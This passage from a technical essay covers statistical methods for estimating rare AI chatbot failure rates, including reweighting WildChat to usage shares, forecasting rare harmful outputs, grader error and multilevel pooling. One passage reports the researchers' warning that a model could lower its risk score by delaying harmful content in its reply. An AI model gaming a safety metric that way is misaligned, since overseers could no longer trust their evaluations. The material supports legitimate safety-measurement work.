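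The target population differs too. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from personal accounts up to September 2026 and excludes enterprise and Codex use. The real failure rates that Williams and colleagues used for checking came from an even narrower subset of traffic, so a WildChat sample weighted perfectly to Signals could still give different rates.

The totals also change quickly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8 per cent after the release of a new image model in April 2026. An analyst can update the weight for a use that already existed in 2023, but the original WildChat contains no conversations with that model to reweight.

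Anthropic's Economic Index classifies the use of its Claude models differently, mostly by work task. In a 2025 edition, coding made up 36 per cent of the sample. The choice of target population greatly affects the weights. Programming was 6.1 per cent of the Australian WildChat conversations, so each programming conversation would count nearly six times in an estimate for Claude but only 0.7 times in one for ChatGPT. These weights are approximate because the two companies define coding differently, and one counts conversations while the other counts messages.

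The index has since added categories that may be more closely related to risk. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures of how complex a task is, how much autonomy Claude has and whether it succeeds, all based on Claude's answers to questions about each transcript. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also classifies what each conversation produced, and separates use in Anthropic's own apps from use through its API. Stratifying by autonomy would be particularly helpful for measuring agent-like failures, but WildChat may have too few high-autonomy conversations for the weighting to work.

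A short sampling period can also make a target unrepresentative. The March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026), covers 5 to 12 February. PPC Land reports that coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations since the previous edition, partly because students in several countries were on holiday. Personal use had risen from 35 to 42 per cent as new, more casual users signed up, and Anthropic had just advertised during the Super Bowl. An outsider who used that week as the target would underweight students' questions for most of the year.

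### Evaluations that already use these methods

Some language-model evaluations already use poststratification, but not necessarily to represent users. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite test questions in the style of 1,200 imagined people, such as a teenage badminton coach, and discarded rewrites that had lost the information needed to answer. If hard questions lost more rewrites than easy ones, the models' scores would be too high. Truong and colleagues therefore divided the original questions into ten strata by how well models did on them, and weighted the surviving rewrites to match the original mix. Their target population was the benchmark itself, so the weighting corrects for their filtering but doesn't make the questions more typical of real use.

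*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applies direct standardization to public rankings of AI agents. To compare two agents, an analyst states a target mix of tasks, checks that both agents attempted every kind of task in it, and only then compares their weighted scores. In a simulation with a known target, this reduced the average error from 1.84 to 1.28 percentage points.

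On real data, uncertainty was a bigger obstacle to ranking agents than the choice of weights. Huang compared the ten highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in all 45 possible pairs. Only five pairs had a clear winner whatever the mix of tasks. One pair's result depended on the mix, and in the other 39 the difference was too small or too uncertain to name a winner. Huang also proposes calculating how much the weights would have to change for the leading agent to lose its lead. This would suit an outsider who has only rough usage shares, because it doesn't require choosing a single target mix.

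An outsider who only wants to know which of two models fails more often may need less exact weights than one who wants the failure rate itself. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), for example, weighted the subjects of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in three ways, including one that gave double weight to science and mathematics. The scores changed but the ranking of models did not, and the leader stayed about 10 percentage points ahead of the second model.

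Usage shares can also weight models instead of prompts. *PowerBench* (2026) measures bias in how 24 models respond to requests that would shift power, and weights each model by its share of real requests. This estimates the bias in actual traffic, but one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, carries 40 per cent of the weight. The results on nationality, AI agents and language held in a repeat analysis without that model.

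None of these evaluations compares a weighted estimate with a failure rate from real use. OpenAI could do this with little extra work, because it already has the graded WildChat replies, the real rates and the usage shares. It could weight the replies by topic and work status, recalculate the errors and publish how much of the gap between 2.44 and 1.75 disappeared. For a fair test, it would need to choose the strata before looking at the results. Otherwise it could try many sets of weights and report the one that happened to fit best.

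## Rare failures, unstable weights and missing strata

Weighting an old dataset such as WildChat to match current use makes a conversation count many times if its kind is rare in the dataset but common now. If failures are also rare, the estimate can depend on whether one of these few conversations contains a failure.

### How one conversation can decide the estimate

An importance weight is a case's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. For strata this is the same as the poststratification weight, but it also works when every case has its own probability of selection. If y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from n cases is

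R = Σ w_i y_i / n

Suppose a sample of 100,000 conversations has 100 on a sensitive subject, but the subject makes up 5 per cent of the target population. Each of the 100 then has a weight of 5 / 0.1 = 50, and every other conversation has a weight of 0.95. One failure among the 100 adds 50 failures per 100,000 to the estimate.

If none of the stratum's 100 conversations fails, the stratum adds nothing to the estimated failure rate, but its true failure rate may not be zero. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure are compatible with any failure rate up to about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 100 conversations the limit is about 3 per cent, so the stratum could still be adding about 150 failures per 100,000 conversations overall.

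The usual check for unstable weights is the effective sample size, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish defined in 1965. With unequal weights it is approximately

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

This equals n when all the weights are the same and falls as they become more unequal. In the example it is 100,000² / (100 × 50² + 99,900 × 0.95²), or about 29,000. Even a value this large does not guarantee a precise estimate, because precision also depends on where the failures are.

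Suppose the true failure rate is 1 per cent in sensitive conversations and 10 per 100,000 in all others, so the rate in the target population is 59.5 per 100,000. The estimate's standard error is then about 50 per 100,000, almost all of it from the 100 sensitive conversations. An unweighted sample of only about 2,400 conversations from the target population would be as precise. If sensitive conversations never failed, the same weighted sample would be as precise as an unweighted one of about 105,000. The formula gives an effective sample size of 29,000 in both cases.

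*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticizes the effective sample size formula for using only the weights. The formula gives a sample the same effective size for every quantity being estimated, even though the sample may be good for estimating one and disastrous for another. Publishing the number of conversations and failures in each heavily weighted stratum would be a more useful warning.

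### When the stratum is empty

If the sample had no sensitive conversations, no weight could represent them. The overall failure rate could be anything from 9.5 per 100,000, if sensitive conversations never fail, to 5,009.5, if they always do. Rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 would give 10 per 100,000, which assumes that sensitive conversations fail at the same rate as the rest.

An analyst can narrow the range only by making an assumption or collecting more data. Assuming that no more than 1 per cent of sensitive conversations fail lowers the upper limit to 59.5 per 100,000, but that limit is only as reliable as the assumption. Even a small sample helps a great deal. If an analyst checks 100 sensitive conversations and finds no failures, the most that the stratum could plausibly add falls from 5,000 per 100,000 to about 150.

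### Trimming weights and merging strata

Trimming caps the weights. With a cap of 10, the sensitive conversations make up about 1 per cent of the weighted sample instead of 5, and each failure among them raises the estimated failure rate by about 10 per 100,000 instead of 50. The effective sample size rises to about 92,000.

At the failure rates above, trimming reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 50 to 41 per 100,000, but most of the remaining error is underestimation. The trimmed estimate averages about 20 per 100,000 when the true rate is 59.5, because trimming in effect changes the target population to one with fewer sensitive conversations. This makes trimming a poor choice for safety measurement, where underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates.

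Merging the thin stratum with a similar one has much the same drawback. Suppose a neighbouring stratum has 1,000 conversations, also makes up 5 per cent of the target and has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. With one failure in each stratum, the merged rate is 2 in 1,100, or 0.18 per cent. The two strata then add 18 failures per 100,000 conversations to the estimate instead of the correct 55. Merging works well only if the two rates are similar, and 100 conversations are too few to check whether they are. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves the thin stratum's rate only part of the way towards its neighbours'.

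### Oversampling risky conversations

Analysts who can still choose their sample can get a more precise estimate by collecting more of the risky cases and giving each a smaller weight. A random sample of 100,000 conversations from the target population would include about 5,000 sensitive ones and reduce the standard error from 50 to 7.7 per 100,000. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the most precise design samples each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example, that design would include about 34,000 sensitive conversations, each with a weight of 0.15, and reduce the standard error to 4.6. To use it, the analyst must know in advance roughly where the failures are.

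The gain grows as the event gets rarer. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of values at least five standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. Ten million ordinary draws would include about three such values. Every draw is useful if the draws come from another distribution that lies entirely in that region and are weighted to correct for the change.

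Williams and colleagues similarly propose, for ChatGPT, selecting conversations in which failure is more likely and then correcting for the selection. A replay of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Even with about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, their search for new kinds of failure could reliably find only those with a rate of at least about 3 per 100,000.

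Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations, and a filter selects 1 conversation in 1,000, including every one that could lead to the failure. The failure rate among the selected conversations is then 1 in 10,000, so 100,000 replays would produce about 10 failures. Random sampling would need 100 million replays to produce as many.

A real filter will miss some dangerous conversations, so the analyst also has to replay some that it did not select. If one of 100,000 of these replays fails, it adds 1 failure per 100,000 to the estimate, which is 100 times the rate the analyst set out to measure. The filter therefore has to miss very few dangerous conversations, or large weights become a problem again.

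### Oversampling harmful replies

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it replied once to each and always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

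To measure such small probabilities with fewer replies, Angell and colleagues changed the model's internal activations so that it complied more often. They sampled replies from this altered model and gave each one the weight

w = (probability of the reply from the original model) / (probability from the altered model)

The support requirement applies here too, so the altered model must be able to produce every reply that the original could. Angell and colleagues guarantee this by mixing the original model's word probabilities into the altered model's, or by switching back to the original model after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

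The comparison used 10,000 ordinary replies per request and excluded requests with no harmful replies. It therefore can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders could not use it on ChatGPT.

Estimating a population's failure rate requires more than a precise failure probability for one request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Sampling more replies to the same requests doesn't reduce the uncertainty about which requests users will make.

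Repeated replies are still useful for comparing models on a fixed set of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores after a few replies per prompt could have quite different failure rates after many. Broadwater treats the replies as independent but acknowledges that shared server conditions could make them less so, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

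### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Oversampling works only if the test produces some failures to count. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures from a test that had none, by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
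2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n future prompts, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b) / a, and convert this score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values tend towards one of three types of distribution, regardless of how the other values are distributed. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores.

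In practice, the exponent of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test of the 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures, but the forecast based on them is that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that fails one time in ten.

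Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each one. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against much larger sets from the same collection. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of 10 and 2 means a factor of 100.

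| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold, from 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method was clearly better, but an error of 1.7 means its forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. Jones and colleagues also report that these forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the normal distribution, so it more often erred by overestimating it.

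Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but that test involved larger probabilities, which leave less room for error on this scale. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under system prompts (standing instructions) written for many different jobs. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not.

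The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would extend the line by another factor of 1,000, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

### Why the forecast needs an unchanged mix

Jones and colleagues assume that test and future prompts come from the same distribution, and their experiments ensure this by randomly splitting one collection of prompts between the two. The forecast therefore adjusts for the number of prompts but not for a change in their mix. They suggest using past conversations or a small trial release to build a representative test, but note that users may find new uses for a model and attackers may change their approach.

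A change in the mix of prompts can matter as much as a change of scale. In the example above, suppose that all the high-scoring prompts belong to one stratum, and that stratum becomes ten times as common. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then be as dangerous as the riskiest of 100,000 was before, so its elicitation probability would be 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. An analyst who knew the new mix could fit a line for each stratum and add up the weighted tails, S(ψ) = Σ s_k S_k(ψ), where s_k is stratum k's share of the target population and S_k is its fitted tail. But each line must be fitted to high scores from its own stratum, so the analyst could not fit one for a stratum missing from the test.

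Even if the mix of prompts doesn't change, the forecast can fail when the test is too small to include a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a test in which optimized attacks made up 0.32 per cent of prompts. A set of 44 test prompts contains 0.14 of these attacks on average, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains nearly three. When the test set contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is usually too low.

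Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to real WildChat prompts flagged as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. This may be because they used a single instruction to a language model to generate all the prompts about each substance, which made those prompts more alike than the ones real users write.

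Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its riskiest prompts follow the line. On the toxic WildChat prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model's ordinary replies. The training needs a large set of prompts that already includes the rare kinds, so it can't help with kinds nobody has collected. They warn that a model could lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by producing the harmful content later in its reply.

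### When the grader's mistakes outnumber the failures

All these estimates also depend on a grader, usually another language model, to recognize a failure. If θ is the true failure rate, a grader that flags a share TPR of real failures (its true-positive rate) and a share FPR of harmless replies (its false-positive rate) reports

measured rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 per 100,000, and the grader catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless replies. It will flag about 101 replies per 100,000, of which about 100 are false alarms. If the true rate doubled, the reported rate would rise only to about 102. Weighting can also magnify false alarms. In the 100 sensitive conversations, each with a weight of 50, this grader has about a 10 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm, and each false alarm would add 50 per 100,000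 to the estimate.

An analyst who knows both error rates can solve the equation for θ, but the estimate of the false-positive rate has to be extremely precise. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent and the analyst believes it is 0.11 per cent, the corrected failure rate comes out below zero. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 1 per 100,000 would take human labels for about 10 million harmless replies.

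*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate a failure rate. The method uses a small set of replies with human labels and a large set with only the grader's labels to estimate the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, while restricting the error rates to a plausible range based on the human labels. A stratified version groups replies by the grader's confidence, makes these estimates separately for each group, and then averages the groups' failure rates, weighted by each group's share of all replies.

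In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the unstratified method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with earlier methods, and the stratified version by up to about 30 per cent. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. But failures in those datasets were far more common than 1 in 100,000. Shen and colleagues' analysis shows that rare failures are harder to estimate because a small mistake in the assumed false-positive rate biases the result (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal mistake in the true-positive rate, where θ is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the bias is about 100,000 times as large.

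A simpler method may capture most of the benefit of stratifying. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested it on datasets already labelled by people. They sorted replies into ten bins by the grader's score, used human labels for only a random sample from each bin, and weighted the bins by size. In their main comparisons, using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent. Sampling some bins more heavily than others sometimes helped more, but could increase the error when the grader was confident about replies whose human labels varied.

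That risk is hard to avoid with rare failures, because if people labelled every bin in proportion to its size, nearly all their labels would go to harmless replies. Suppose the grader above checks 1 million replies, of which 10 are failures. It flags about 1,009, and people can check all of these and find the 9 real failures among them. To look for failures that the grader missed, they also check 1,000 of the other replies, each with a weight of about 1,000. If they found the one remaining failure, it would add 100 per 100,000 to the estimate. If they found none, which is far more likely, the upper limit on the rate of missed failures would still be about 300 per 100,000. Lowering that limit to 1 per 100,000 would take about 300,000 human labels with no failures among them.

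## The Xbox election survey and estimates for thin strata

Analysts often have only a few dozen conversations from a stratum, and can rarely afford hundreds of thousands of human labels for it. Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, combines each thin stratum's data with data from similar strata, then weights all the strata by their shares of the target population. Survey statisticians have developed the method since 1997, largely to estimate opinion in each US state from national polls. Its best-known test used an election survey of Xbox players.

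### A sample of young men

During the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, users of the Xbox gaming platform could answer a daily poll about how they would vote. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues) analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 of these users. Men made up 93 per cent of the sample but 47 per cent of voters. People aged 18 to 29 made up 65 per cent of the sample but 19 per cent of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52 per cent of the two-party vote.

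Weighting by sex alone would have counted each woman 15 times as much as each man. Wang and colleagues wanted to adjust for eight characteristics at once: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Their combinations form 176,256 strata, so each stratum had fewer than two respondents on average. Since most respondents were young men, many strata for other groups must have been empty.

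### The regression and the weighted sum

The first step is a logistic regression that estimates support for Obama in every stratum, including the empty ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = α₀ + α₁v + a_state + a_age + a_sex + …

Here v is Obama's share of the vote in that state at the previous election, and each of the eight characteristics has its own a term. An ordinary regression would estimate the effect of each age group separately. In a multilevel regression, the effects of all the age groups share a distribution:

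a_age ~ Normal(0, σ²_age)

The analyst estimates σ_age, the typical size of the differences between age groups, from the same data. The smaller σ_age is, the more strongly the model pulls the effect of a thinly sampled age group towards zero and away from the estimate based on that group's data alone. Wang and colleagues fitted one such regression to predict whether a person supported either major candidate, and a second to predict whether people who supported one of the two preferred Obama.

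The second step is ordinary poststratification, with the model's estimates in place of raw averages:

estimate = Σ N_j p_j / Σ N_j

N_j is the number of voters in stratum j. Wang and colleagues took these numbers from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. There were more strata than voters polled, so the weights were rough too.

For an empty stratum, the regression combines the separate effects of its characteristics. This can badly underestimate the failure rate when a combination is riskier than those effects imply. In the earlier raking example, the rate of 5 failures per 100,000 in short chats doubles with length and quadruples with technical content. If the sample had no long technical conversations, a regression of this kind would predict a rate of 40 per 100,000 for them, when the true rate was 200.

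### How close the estimates came

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points and the median was 1.8. For women aged 65 and over, who are not a typical Xbox audience, the estimate was 49.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent in the 2012 exit poll.

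The estimates for some other groups were worse, differing from the exit poll by 7 points among white moderates and 5 points among white independents. The national figure could still be accurate because errors in different groups partly cancel, but that doesn't help someone who needs the rate for one group.

The study covers a single election, and Wang and colleagues did the analysis afterwards, although they used only population figures available beforehand. It also can't show how much the multilevel model contributed to the accuracy of the estimates. Party, ideology and past vote predict how someone will vote very strongly, and a simpler method with the same variables might have done well. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* cites the centre's earlier study of such polls, which found that the choice of variables mattered much more for accuracy than the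 statistical method. Pew also notes the practical drawback that MRP needs a separate model for every outcome. A developer tracking 20 kinds of failure would need 20 models.

### Partial pooling by hand

The multilevel model partially pools thin strata. Suppose a chatbot has no failures in 50 conversations of one kind, while similar strata have an average failure rate of 1 per cent. In a simplified version of the calculation, the pooled estimate lies between 0 and 1 per cent.

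Let m be the average rate of the similar strata, s the number of failures in the thin stratum and n its number of conversations. If the true rates of the strata follow a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the estimate is

(νm + s) / (ν + n)

The neighbouring strata count as much as ν extra conversations with a failure rate of m. If the true rates have a standard deviation of τ across strata, then ν = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1, so the neighbouring strata count for more when the true rates are more alike.

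| Assumed spread between strata (τ) | Neighbours' weight in conversations (ν) | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 9,899 | 0.99% |
| 0.5 points | 395 | 0.89% |
| 1 point | 98 | 0.66% |
| 2 points | 24 | 0.32% |
| 5 points | 3 | 0.06% |

With a spread of 1 point, for example, the estimate is (98 × 0.01 + 0) / (98 + 50) = 0.66 per cent. Under the model, the rate has about a 95 per cent probability of being below 2 per cent, whereas the 50 conversations alone are compatible with rates up to about 6 per cent. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption that the strata are similar.

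If the stratum makes up 5 per cent of the target population, it adds 44 failures per 100,000 conversations to the overall estimate when the assumed spread is 0.5 points, and 16 when it is 2 points. The analyst can try to estimate the spread from the other strata, but rare failures make this hard. If every stratum had a true rate of exactly 1 per cent, about 61 per cent of samples of 50 conversations would contain no failures. With a spread of 1 point, about 67 per cent would. With twenty such strata, the analyst could not tell the two cases apart, so the result would depend mostly on the initial assumption.

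Some analysts fix ν. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) sets it to 2 when predicting whether an AI system will pass a benchmark item. That value may suit success rates near the middle of the range, but here it would give an estimate of 0.04 per cent and nearly discard the neighbours' data.

### When the method fails

Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested MRP on 89 public policy questions, each with at least 25,000 respondents. They treated each question's respondents as the population, so they knew the "true" opinion in each state. For each question, they then drew 1,500 respondents at random and used MRP to estimate every state's opinion, repeating this 200 times.

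The average correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. The method did well on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, where the correlation averaged 0.81, but it averaged only 0.51 on all other questions. Simply averaging each state's respondents usually did even worse than the method.

Two conditions explained most of the variation. One was how well the state-level predictors, here the presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives, matched real differences in opinion. The other was how much opinion varied between states compared with within them. In a national sample of 1,500, about half the states have fewer than 20 respondents, so the model draws their estimates strongly towards whatever the predictors imply. Buttice and Highton confirmed this with simulated surveys:

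| | Little variation between states | Much variation between states |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state-level predictors | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Strong state-level predictors | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The figures are average correlations with the truth. They varied little with how well age, sex, race and education predicted an individual's opinion. The uncertainty estimates were also unreliable. Even when both conditions were favourable, intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time did so only 79 per cent of the time.

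Several of the method's developers and users replied in *Mister P* (Lax, Phillips and Ghitza, 2013), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. They agreed that good state-level predictors are crucial and that nobody should run the method blindly. But they argued that Buttice and Highton had understated the method's accuracy, because even a survey of 25,000 people includes only a handful from the smallest states, which made the "true" values noisy. Lax and Phillips estimated that the real correlations were about a third higher.

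A third seems too high, because they put the average reliability of the true values at about 0.8 in one of the surveys, and the usual correction for that would raise a correlation by only about 12 per cent. Ghitza recalculated the results, treating MRP estimates from the full data as the true values, and got correlations about 40 per cent higher. This test favours MRP, because errors the model makes in both the small sample and the full data cancel out.

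In the exchange that Gelman (2013) published a few days later, both sides accepted that a researcher with only one dataset is still left not knowing how good the estimates are. Buttice and Highton said they had looked for a way to tell from a single sample whether the predictors were good enough, and had not found one. Lax and Phillips were more hopeful that such checks could be developed.

For a chatbot, the natural counterpart to a state's previous vote would be the previous model's failure rate in the same stratum. That rate probably predicts most kinds of failure well, but it would miss a failure that is new in the latest model.

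### Waymo's crashes by city and software version

Insurers have used partial pooling for decades under the name credibility theory. They set a client's premium partly by the client's own claims and partly by the average for all clients. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The weight on a city's own crash rate is

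Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the city's mileage and K is larger when rates vary a lot within cities and little between them. This has the same form as n / (n + ν), the weight that the thin stratum's own data received above. Jang's published weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. The table gives crashes of any severity per million miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
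|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin had the highest crash rate and the fewest miles, so pooling moved its estimate the most, from 10.15 almost to the overall average of 5.59. Austin now looks slightly safer than San Francisco. If Austin's true rate were 6.12, it should have had about 45 crashes, but it had 74, a difference too large to explain by chance if its mileage is right.

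The mileage is probably wrong, however. Jang had no mileage for the exact period, so he gave Austin 6.3 per cent of the total, its share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. That share implies about 10.8 million miles in Austin by the end of 2025, while the Waymo city figures given earlier show 15.8 million by the end of March 2026. Austin would have had to add about 5 million miles in those three months, but Jang's estimate for the whole period is 7.3 million. If the true figure for the period was 12 million, for example, Austin's rate was about 6.2 and the pooled estimate was nearly right, but only by luck, because the formula doesn't account for errors in the mileage.

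Jang's full model also has an effect for each software version and for each combination of city and version. This helps with new releases, which start with almost no miles. But if a new release is worse than its predecessors, its estimate will at first stay close to theirs, when a regulator most needs to see the difference.

To test the approach, Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Partial pooling did far better than treating all cities as one, largely because a single pool doesn't allow for a new city to differ from the rest. A more complex version that gave more weight to data from cities with similar streets did no better, and simulations suggested that it would take about twelve cities to detect any advantage.

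The forecasts for cities where the model had no crash data are less convincing. The medians were 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below the lowest observed rate of 2.90. According to the model's coefficients, the software version behind most of the crashes has about six times the baseline rate. The forecasts seem to leave that effect out, which may explain why they are so low.

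### Drawing a hazardous stratum towards a safe average

Partial pooling reduces the average error across many strata if their true rates roughly follow the distribution that the model assumes. Even then, it can make the estimate for an exceptional stratum much worse, and in safety work that stratum is often the one that matters.

Suppose another stratum in the worked example has 5 failures in 50 conversations and a true failure rate of 10 per cent. With an assumed spread of 0.5 points, the pooled estimate is (395 × 0.01 + 5) / (395 + 50), or 2.0 per cent. With a spread of 1 point, it is 4.0 per cent. If the stratum makes up 5 per cent of use, the 2.0 per cent estimate would make the overall rate too low by about 400 failures per 100,000 conversations.

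If a stratum's true failure rate were 1 per cent, only about one in 7,000 samples of 50 conversations would contain five or more failures. Five failures in 50 are therefore a clear warning that the true rate may be higher. Publishing only the pooled estimate hides that warning, so the raw counts should always appear beside it. The best response to such a result is to collect more conversations of that kind. With 5,000 of them, even the stronger of these two pulls would lower a rate of 10 per cent only to 9.3.

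Pooling only strata that are plausibly alike also helps. The statistical model should not use data from greetings and recipe requests to estimate results for conversations with people in acute danger just because a dataset labels them all "personal". A predictor that identifies dangerous strata in advance, such as a clinician's rating of severity, would let the model pull each stratum's estimate towards those of strata with similar severity instead of towards the overall average.

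Even careful analysis is likely to produce estimates that are too close together. Lax and Phillips report that with samples of 1,000, the spread between states in MRP estimates was about 78 per cent of its true size. So the highest-risk strata will tend to look safer than they are, and the lowest-risk ones more dangerous, as happened to Phoenix.

### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

Testing an AI agent on one long task can cost hundreds of dollars, so many evaluations have few results in each category. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits multilevel models to such data. The software groups repeated attempts by question, questions by subject and subjects by broader domain, and partially pools the results at each level, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues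 say the models remain stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, though much of the stability at that size comes from the pooling.

Later work broadly supports the approach. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the same software and found that its estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were about four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a standard resampling method. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped similar test prompts in a hierarchical model and reduced the average error by 4 to 73 per cent. NIST, the US standards institute, found that well-specified models of this kind gave much the same accuracy figures as simpler methods but estimated uncertainty more efficiently.

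These studies apply only the regression half of MRP. They estimate how a model performs on a set of test questions, without weighting the results to match the people who use the model.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to adding the other half. Its model partially pools success rates within a domain such as coding, but keeps coding and reasoning separate because failures at one may be weak evidence about the other. It then multiplies each rate by that task's share of use and adds up the results. The analyst can enter ranges instead of single values for the average rate and the strength of pooling, and gets a range of answers. In the worked example, an analyst who thought the spread was between 0.5 and 2 points would report a failure rate of 0.32 to 0.89 per cent.

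Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, however, had no real usage data for their main experiments, so they weighted two coding and two reading benchmarks by the number of questions in each. They say such weights are unsuitable for real deployments. Their results also show how much neighbouring strata can differ. GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55 per cent on the other. If there had been little data on the second, pooling the two would have greatly overstated the model's accuracy on it.

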